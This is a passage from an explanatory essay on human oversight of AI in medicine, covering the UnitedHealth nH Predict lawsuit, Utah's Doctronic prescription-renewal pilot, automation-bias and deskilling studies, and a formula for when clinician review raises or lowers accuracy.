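In 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the tool overrode physicians' decisions and led the company to end payment too early, so that families had to pay for care themselves, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. They also allege that employees who departed from the tool's prediction faced discipline or dismissal. STAT, a health news site, reported that year that managers had set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length.

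A 1% margin on a single 20-day stay is less than five hours. Even if managers applied the target to an employee's average, an employee who allowed one patient an extra week would have had to cut a week in total from other patients' stays. An employee under such a target might know that a patient was not ready to go home and still have little freedom to act on it.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. If that is right, the tool was advisory and clinicians were free to depart from it.

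The best-known figure in the complaint is that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this rate can't be assumed to hold for all denials. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and at least 180 reversals, and no one would re-examine the other 99,800. Appeals are therefore weak evidence of the overall error rate, and they would correct few of the errors. A patient who appeals may also have to pay for the nursing home or leave it while waiting for the result.

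The court has narrowed the case to a question about human review. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim let only the contract-based claims proceed and held that federal Medicare law displaced several of the others, according to Midpage's case summary, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). The plaintiffs rely on plan documents stating that clinicians would make coverage decisions (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*). They could therefore win even if the tool's predictions were good, provided they show that clinicians did not really decide. A clinician who examined each case but was far too strict would not have broken that promise. California's SB 1120 makes a similar promise a legal duty for health plans that the state regulates.

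Much of the evidence on that question is in UnitedHealth's files. The company opposed the plaintiffs' requests for documents, but on 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge granted them wholly or partly in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The company must disclose internal records on whether it designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. Records showing how often clinicians approved more days than the tool predicted, and what happened to the clinicians who did, would be especially useful. If clinicians often approved longer stays without consequences, UnitedHealth's account would be hard to dispute.

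That order decided what the company must disclose, not whether the allegations are true. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence supporting a class action to September. In August the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken objects in its *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year before. Three years into the case, no court had ruled on who or what decided when these patients' care would end.

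### Doctronic's prescription renewals

Utah has openly delegated a smaller decision, renewing prescriptions, to Doctronic's software. Under the company's October 2025 agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the software may renew prescriptions for 192 listed medicines, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. Physicians review every renewal in advance in the first of the pilot's three phases, but only a monthly sample by the last. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

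On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signatories complained that they had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. They also argued that every renewal needs a new clinical assessment, because the dose may need to change, side effects may have appeared or the medicine may have stopped working. Without that assessment, they wrote, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

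Sara Gerke and colleagues raised similar objections in *Utah's Prescription-Renewal Pilot Program* (2026), published in the New England Journal of Medicine. According to Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that backed the board, they consider monitoring treatment, adjusting doses and reassessing patients to be core medical work, better suited to licensed professionals than to software. Public Citizen also cites them and the legal scholar Michelle Mello as warning that review could become occasional as the pilot advances, and as arguing that software that prescribes by itself is probably a medical device that the FDA should examine.

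The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so patients were already getting the normal standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. Their reply answers the objection to the first phase but not to the later phases, when patients would receive medicine before a physician had looked at the request.

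The exchange also showed that the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can stop the pilot by ending the agreement for any reason, while the board, which has the medical expertise, can only advise. The office relies on outside clinicians and on data that Doctronic reports. The board has since formed a working group that meets regularly with the office to discuss pilots.

Doctronic defends the pilot as a way to improve access to care. In its proposal, which is part of the agreement, the company notes that all but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. A patient who cannot get an appointment may run out of medicine, and a gap in taking a blood thinner can be more dangerous than a renewal without a fresh assessment. The board described what a doctor should do, but the company also argues that in practice clinicians often renew prescriptions without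 speaking to the patient, or after a standard set of questions. Software that asks every patient about side effects and other medicines may be more thorough than a doctor approving a list of requests at the end of the day.

But that doctor usually has the patient's record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should require access to existing health records, given how much information clinicians elsewhere usually have when they renew a prescription. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, considers renewals relatively low-risk, but he told Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, that a patient's blood tests might be a reason to adjust or stop a medicine.

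Missing records also limit what the first phase can prove. The state compares the software's decisions with those of the reviewing physicians. If the physicians see only the information that the software collected, they will tend to agree with it even when an unseen blood test would have changed both decisions. High agreement would then show only that the software makes the decisions a doctor would make with the same incomplete information.

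The evidence from before the launch came from urgent care rather than prescription renewals. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care video or phone consultations, in which the company's AI produced a treatment plan that matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's chief executive co-wrote the study. Urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, whereas a safe renewal can depend on months of test results and on how a long-standing illness has changed.

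About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. When the software and a clinician disagreed, Doctronic rated the medical risk as minor-to-moderate or lower. Outside testers found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate manipulation, but officials thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotal reports that patients might gain from service in several languages and at any hour.

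### How much can 250 reviewed renewals show?

Under the original agreement, the pilot could leave its first phase after 250 patients. If about 1.2% of renewals contained a dangerous error, physicians reviewing 250 renewals would still have a 5% chance of seeing none (0.988^250 ≈ 0.05). A clean record would therefore be compatible with around 12 dangerous renewals in every 1,000. The 250 renewals would also have been spread across 192 medicines, little more than one each on average, so a problem specific to one drug could easily have gone unnoticed.

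The state later tightened the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines must now reach 250 renewals separately before it can advance, and the office must still approve the move. The state also removed butalbital (a headache medicine) and flecainide (which treats irregular heartbeats) from the list. Doctronic's AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September 2026. The old rule would probably have let the entire pilot advance, but at most two groups could have reached the new threshold.

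The original agreement lists the measures the state will track, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no thresholds for them. Utah's newer pilots, in which AI systems may recommend new treatments for a few conditions, are stricter. Two physicians must approve each prescription at first, and the system must reach at least 95% agreement with physicians before it can advance. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, the state now also expects companies to publish how often human reviewers disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with each other. Without the second number, a 5% disagreement rate is hard to interpret, since two doctors might disagree just as often.

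On 4 November 2026 Tanner reported that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request. The agreement's original 12 months ended in October, so the pilot appears to have continued beyond its first term. The software had not yet been allowed to act first, and the failures the board feared and most of the promised savings in doctors' time were still hypothetical.

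For now, the reviewing physician can stop a bad renewal if the information on the screen shows the problem. In the later phases, stopping it would depend on the patient, the pharmacist and the software's rules for referring cases. The pharmacist will know that an AI issued the renewal, but may have no more access to the patient's blood tests than the software has.

A licensed physician's name will still appear on every prescription. The state says the physician approves each one "either directly or through the protocol" that physicians set for the AI. A physician who approves only the protocol does not review each patient's renewal and may never see the request. An injured patient could still sue, but the agreement protects the physician from state discipline for being the named prescriber in reliance on the AI, provided the physician has no direct contact with the patient or with another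 healthcare provider.

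## Do human reviewers catch the model's mistakes?

Human review protects a patient from a model's mistake only if the reviewer notices the mistake and is willing to reject the output. Hospitals rarely know how often this happens, because nobody records the mistakes that go unnoticed. Researchers therefore test doctors on cases with known answers, show them some wrong advice and count how often the doctors follow it.

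### When the advice is wrong

The best-known figures come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an experiment now mainly of historical interest because its AI was not real. In it, 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for breast images. They thought a new AI product had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

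Only five of the radiologists were very experienced, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), so the 45.5% figure is based on about 60 readings. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of any product a hospital would buy. The researchers did not test how the radiologists performed without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging points out. Correct suggestions probably helped some radiologists reach answers they would have missed alone, so part of the gap between 82.3% with correct suggestions and 45.5% with wrong ones comes from the benefit of the correct suggestions rather than the harm of the wrong ones.

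Two smaller studies did include unaided readings. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Working alone, they found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed, but with the AI switched on, they found 39%. When the AI marked nothing, they looked less carefully or trusted their suspicions less.

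False alarms can mislead readers too, although experience may help. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked aneurysms that did not exist. Inexperienced readers called those scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only 7 of 30 after seeing the marks. Very experienced readers called them unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings with or without the marks. Nine readers are too few to establish whether experience protects people in general, and Dratsch's very experienced radiologists followed many wrong suggestions.

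A doctor who agrees with a wrong output has not necessarily been swayed by it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI suggested diagnoses during every consultation, but in about half of them the software hid the suggestions from the doctor. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% of the time if not. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred anyway, because the cases were difficult and misled doctors and software alike. The remaining 17 points could be due to chance. (One of the affiliations listed in the paper is Medsys AI, which makes the system.)

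That result makes automation bias look smaller, but it doesn't make review look more reliable. A reviewer who independently makes the same mistake as the model will approve the output, believing it is correct. Review works best where people and models make different mistakes, and a hospital can't assume that they do.

People also follow bad advice from human experts. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. The advice lowered accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. A junior doctor who defers to a mistaken consultant makes much the same error as one who defers to a mistaken model, though a consultant does not usually advise on every patient in a hospital, as a model can.

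### Does training protect reviewers?

Training people to question a model's output might help them catch its mistakes. For the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a model now well behind the best. Half the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

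Graders scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the scores average all six cases and the loss came entirely from the three with planted errors, physicians lost about 28 points on each of those three. Physicians could choose whether to use the AI, and about 70% in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

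The trial shows that trained physicians do worse with flawed advice than with perfect advice. It had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented larger losses or done nothing.

### How can researchers measure appropriate reliance?

To judge reviewers fairly, researchers need to know what the reviewers would have answered alone and how often they reject good advice or accept bad advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook to answer multiple-choice questions, and cites the passages it used. CORA runs on the language model Llama-4 Scout, which they chose partly because a hospital can run it on its own computers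 and keep patient data there.

Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, the physician first committed to an answer, then saw CORA's answer with its citations and rated whether each cited passage supported that answer. The physician then kept or changed the original answer. CORA's errors were its own, not planted by the researchers, and the invitation had not warned physicians to expect them.

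Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% before they saw CORA's answer to 82.6% afterwards. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The paper also gives enough counts to calculate how well the physicians did when CORA was right and when it was wrong.

| | Decisions | Physician right before seeing CORA | Physician right after |
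|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |

When CORA was wrong, physicians ended up with the right answer only about a third of the time, compared with about half the time before they saw CORA's answer. CORA helped much more often than it hurt because it was right on seven questions out of eight.

Chanda and colleagues describe this behaviour with two measures from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person adopts the AI's correct answer after starting with a wrong one. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person keeps a correct answer when the AI's is wrong:

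Relative AI reliance = 110 / 171 = 64.3%

Relative self-reliance = 31 / 48 = 64.6%

Both measures exclude decisions where the physician and the AI were initially both right or both wrong. A physician who copied every answer from CORA would have scored 100% for AI reliance and 0% for self-reliance, and one who ignored it would have scored the reverse. An ideal reviewer would score 100% on both. These physicians scored somewhere in between, so they neither copied the AI blindly nor reliably told its good answers from its bad ones.

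The two percentages are nearly equal, but they represent very different numbers of mistakes. Physicians gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong advice 17 times and kept a wrong answer against its right advice 61 times. (The other six changes from right to wrong must have occurred when CORA agreed with the physician's original answer.) A hospital worried only about automation bias would overlook the larger group of errors.

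The measures also explain how average accuracy can rise while reviewers miss most of the AI's mistakes. At these rates, each case where only the AI is right brings an expected gain of 0.643 correct answers, and each case where only the physician is right brings an expected loss of 0.354. The advice would lower overall accuracy only if cases where only the physician is right outnumbered those where only the AI is right by about 1.8 to 1. In this study, there were 48 of the former and 171 of the latter. The same reasoning may reconcile the British eye-tracking results with MASAI, a large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez also reviews, because readers can miss more of the cancers that an AI overlooks and still find more cancers in total. Radiologists in MASAI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading.

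Some of the improvement with CORA might have come from physicians thinking about the question a second time, since no group reconsidered its answers without the AI. This effect was probably small, because in the 44 decisions where both the physician and CORA were wrong at first, no physician went on to find the right answer. However, CORA's wrong answer may have discouraged some physicians from looking further.

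### Do citations help reviewers find errors?

Software companies and hospitals often treat citations as the main safeguard against a language model's errors, because the reader can check the source. In Chanda's study, physicians read the sources, and those who drew different conclusions from them behaved very differently.

When physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer in 93 of 121 cases (76.9%) if they thought at least one citation supported it, and in 17 of 50 (34%) if they thought none did. When physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if no citation seemed to support CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if any did.

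In 23 of these 48 cases, physicians thought a source supported a wrong answer, though no source could have. Chanda and colleagues suggest that many such passages were about the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence needed to settle the question. Lawyers risk the same mistake when a cited case exists and deals with the right subject but does not establish the point. Checking that a source is relevant is quick and feels like verification, so a reviewer who has done it may not check further.

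The contrast between 23 of 25 and 8 of 23 does not prove that citations caused physicians to give in. The researchers did not randomly assign supportive citations to answers. Physicians judged for themselves whether the citations were supportive, after they had seen CORA's answer. Those who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch. Some may have been persuaded by the answer first and then read the citation generously. The questions with plausible-looking citations may also have been the ones where the wrong answer was most tempting. Any of these would produce the same pattern even if the citations had no influence. The groups are also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% (8 of 23) runs from 17% to 53%.

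An experiment could tell these explanations apart by showing physicians right and wrong answers, each randomly paired with passages that prove the answer, passages that only share its topic, passages that contradict it, or no passages. If physicians gave up right answers more often when they saw passages that only shared the topic than when they saw none, the citations would be the cause.

Rejecting every answer without a supportive citation would not solve the problem either. In 75 cases, physicians saw no supportive citation and either they or CORA, but not both, had the right answer. CORA was right in 50 of them. Because the physicians strongly resisted CORA's answers in these cases, they kept 23 right answers but missed 33 corrections.

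### Do explanations help?

The usual way to explain a model's prediction from a medical image is a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction. This ought to help a reviewer see where the model went wrong, but heatmaps did not enable clinicians to recognise a bad model in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The biased predictions lowered this by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

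Heatmaps also seem to add little when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the research, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when a heatmap was added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which heatmaps led radiologists to accept both correct and incorrect diagnoses faster. A heatmap shows where the model found its evidence but not why that evidence points to one disease rather than another. Sánchez adds that such explanations are approximations calculated after the prediction, so they may not match how the model reached it.

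Explanations in words have done better in at least one experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases, and the researchers left GPT-4's errors in place. Compared with working without AI, a step-by-step account of the reasoning improved accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, a statistically significant gain. A diagnosis with little or no explanation improved it by 5 points and a list of five possible diagnoses by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

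A step-by-step account gives a radiologist separate claims to compare with the scan. If the text describes a mass in the liver and the liver looks normal, the radiologist has reason to doubt the conclusion. But the step-by-step output was also slightly more accurate (16 of 20 diagnoses right, against 15 for the plain version), which may explain some of its advantage. After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, its lead over working alone was statistically significant, but its lead over the plain version no longer was.

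Jabbour and Spitzer tested different explanations of different errors, so their results are compatible. A written argument can expose a factual error that a specialist can check. It is less likely to reveal a bias in the model's training, and a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis could persuade a reader who can't check its steps.

### Can a warning signal direct attention to errors?

If reviewers can't check every output thoroughly, it would help to tell them which ones need the most attention. In the RSNA's press release, Dratsch suggested showing users the system's confidence in each output. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger version of this idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three.

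Half the physicians saw only the advice. The others first learned how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, so they would not expect it to be perfect. For each case they also saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, which the researchers derived by averaging the output of three language models from different families. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the first (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

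This result is encouraging, particularly because a hospital could produce the signals automatically. But the trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one helped. The average score also doesn't show whether physicians rejected more bad advice, accepted more good advice, or both. Measuring relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would separate these two effects.

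The planted errors raise a more serious doubt. The researchers inserted them into ChatGPT's advice, so the three other models were not especially likely to share them and may have detected them easily. When ChatGPT itself makes a mistake, perhaps because a patient's symptoms closely resemble those of a more common disease, the other models may make the same mistake. The light would then be green when the physician most needed a warning, and a physician who had learned to rely on it might check that case less carefully than they would without it. A trial using errors that models make naturally, as Chanda's did, would show how often this happens.

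### Should reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer?

Another approach is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's, which puts their own judgement on record and makes any disagreement obvious. All the physicians in Chanda's study worked this way, yet they gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where CORA's wrong answer seemed to have support. Committing first is therefore not enough to protect a reviewer. The study can't show whether it helps at all, because no group saw CORA's answer first.

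Everett and colleagues ran a randomised trial comparing physicians who consulted an AI at the start with physicians who consulted it only after forming their own opinion. Both groups diagnosed more accurately than physicians using conventional resources, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions. Its summary of the trial does not identify either order as better.

Recording an answer before seeing the AI's takes more of a doctor's time, which may be hard to justify for routine outputs. But it lets a hospital calculate both reliance measures for real cases once the correct diagnosis is known. A record of approvals alone doesn't show whether a doctor agreed with the model or deferred to it. Doctors may also defer for non-medical reasons. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University of London, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational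 study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that agreeing with an AI could seem less risky than defending an override that turned out to be wrong.

### Do reviewers lose their skills?

A reviewer who can catch errors today may be less able to do so after years of working with AI. The first evidence of this from clinical practice came from four endoscopy centres in Poland, where Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, but doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it.

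According to Zhou's (2025) summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived. In the following three months, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years' experience.

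Critics proposed several other explanations. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre that the total number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that someone with almost three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. It is also unclear whether patients were randomly assigned to colonoscopies without AI.

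The patients in the two periods also differed, but one known difference should have raised the detection rate rather than lowered it. Men are more likely than women to have adenomas, and according to Zhou, the share of men rose from 38% to 45% after the software arrived. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, though they could adjust only for factors they had measured.

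Other outcomes did not clearly worsen. The doctors found an average of 0.54 adenomas per colonoscopy before and 0.43 after, a difference that could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes these results as difficult to reconcile with a real loss of skill. They could also mean that doctors missed mainly small growths, which would matter less to patients. In a reply published in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), Budzyń and two co-authors said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

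A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies as each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%. The three inexperienced doctors with the lowest starting rates performed few colonoscopies in the last phase, which pushed up the group's final figure. After adjustment for differences between individual doctors, the inexperienced group did about as well after using AI as before.

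The Norwegian result is reassuring but does not refute the Polish one. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The trial's margin of error also allows for a drop among them from 28.3% to about 23%. The Polish doctors were switching between colonoscopies with and without AI in the same weeks, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill might disappear once the AI is gone. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and his Polish co-authors had noted in their reply that people's eyes seem to move less across the screen when software marks polyps for them, which might explain such a loss. Doctors who get used to waiting for a mark could perform worse on a day without AI and recover when they return to searching for themselves.

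Experiments outside medicine have found that help from AI can leave people less able to work alone soon afterwards. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants who had solved 12 fraction problems with AI then solved fewer problems without it than a control group did, and skipped more. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study by Rani and colleagues in which people judged whether claims were true, a task closer to a reviewer's work. AI improved their accuracy while they used it. But over several weeks, they got no better at judging claims before consulting it and got worse at judging new claims immediately afterwards. The study had no group that went without AI throughout, so boredom or harder claims might explain the decline.

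These experiments are more relevant to trainees than to doctors with 28 years of practice, because a trainee may never acquire the skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also cites a study of high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, in which students with unrestricted AI did better in practice sessions but worse in a later test without it. A version that guided students instead of doing the work for them avoided most of that harm.

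Van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors who use AI may reasonably practise some skills less and spend the time on others, provided that hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI fails or misleads. They recommend measuring doctors' performance both with and without AI, and scheduling periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. If it is switched off during real procedures, beginners, at least, could miss polyps that the AI would have shown them. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in about 8 more patients per 100 with the software than before they had it. Simulated cases avoid this risk, and an instructor can include errors that the AI has made.

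## When does adding a human make the decision worse?

A reviewer can reject a model's right answers as well as its wrong ones. This harm often doesn't show up in trials of AI assistance, because they compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't. That comparison shows whether a doctor should consult a model. Deciding whether a person should have to approve every output requires comparing the reviewed answers with the model's answers alone.

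In the dermatology study of CORA, physicians improved after they saw the system's answers, but their final accuracy of 82.6% was still below the 87.5% that CORA scored alone. They avoided 31 of its errors but got 67 cases wrong that it had answered correctly, so giving them the final say resulted in 36 fewer correct answers.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that a model is right with probability a, and that a reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and wrongly overturns a share o of its right answers. Then:

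Accuracy after review = a + (1 − a)c − ao

Human review raises accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. Suppose the model is right with probability a, and the reviewer corrects a fraction c of its wrong outputs but wrongly overrides a fraction o of its right ones. Review then raises accuracy only if (1 − a)c > ao. Equivalently, c/o must exceed a/(1 − a), the odds that the model is right.

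Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but overturns 8% of its right answers. In 1,000 cases, the model gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The reviewer fixes 40 of the wrong answers and spoils 72 of the right ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86.8%. The reviewer has real skill and is five times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but accuracy still falls because right answers outnumber wrong ones by nine to one.

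The skill a reviewer needs rises quickly as models improve. The table shows how many right answers a reviewer who corrects 40% of the model's errors can overturn before accuracy starts to fall.

| Model's accuracy | Most right answers the reviewer can overturn |
|---|---|
| 80% | 10% |
| 90% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

Correcting 40% of the errors may also become harder as the model improves, because a better model makes fewer obvious mistakes. A reviewer who approves everything corrects no errors and overturns no correct outputs (c = 0 and o = 0), which wastes time but leaves accuracy unchanged. Review can lower accuracy only when the reviewer changes the model's output.

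### When some errors cost more than others

Accuracy gives all errors equal weight, but few hospitals or courts would want to. If the errors a reviewer corrects would have caused an average harm of H, and the errors the reviewer introduces cause an average harm of K, review reduces total harm when (1 − a)cH > aoK. For the reviewer above, the corrected errors would have to be, on average, more than 1.8 times as harmful as the new ones (72/40).

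Suppose a model decides which of 1,000 emergency patients to admit. Wrongly sending a patient home does 20 units of harm, and an unnecessary admission does one. The model wrongly sends 30 patients home and admits 70 unnecessarily, for a total of 670 units. A reviewer corrects 40% of each kind of error, leaving 18 and 42, but introduces 72 new errors. If all 72 are unnecessary admissions, total harm falls to 474 units, even though accuracy drops from 90% to 86.8%. But if just 11 of them are patients wrongly sent home, total harm is 683 units, more than without the review.

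A hospital could avoid that second outcome by letting the reviewer overturn discharges but not admissions. Kentucky's bail system has a similar asymmetry. Review also takes doctors' time, and its benefit has to outweigh that.

### Do doctors improve on a strong model?

The best-known evidence against review is now mainly of historical interest because it comes from a trial of GPT-4. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Graders who didn't know which group had written each answer scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The median score for physicians was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

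The physicians in the GPT-4 group may not have seen the answers that scored 92%, because they could ask the chatbot whatever they liked, whereas the researchers had refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in *From Tool to Teammate* by having 70 physicians paste each case into a customised version of GPT-4, which gave its own assessment. Physicians who consulted it from the start scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing its assessment and 82% afterwards. The AI alone scored 87% (the abstract gives 90%), and neither group's final score differed significantly from the AI's.

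Using the chatbot better therefore seems to close most of the gap Goh and colleagues found. The physicians still spent more than ten minutes on each case without measurably improving on the AI's own answer.

Both trials used the same six cases and scoring system, so they are not fully independent. The score for the AI alone came from three runs in the first trial and 30 answers in the second. The final diagnosis was worth only two of the 19 points. Many of the others rewarded listing the findings for and against each diagnosis. A language model does this in seconds, but a physician with an hour for six cases may cut it short. The AI's lead on the final diagnosis could therefore be smaller than its lead in the total score.

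Physicians who consulted the AI from the start scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first. An experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, reported in *Who Goes First?* (Chappidi, 2022), suggests why. Radiologists who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first therefore probably raises both c, the share of the model's errors that reviewers correct, and o, the share of its correct answers that they wrongly override. With a model that is right 90% of the time, each extra percentage point of o cancels nine extra points of c, so requiring reviewers to answer first, which is meant to protect them from automation bias, can easily lower accuracy.

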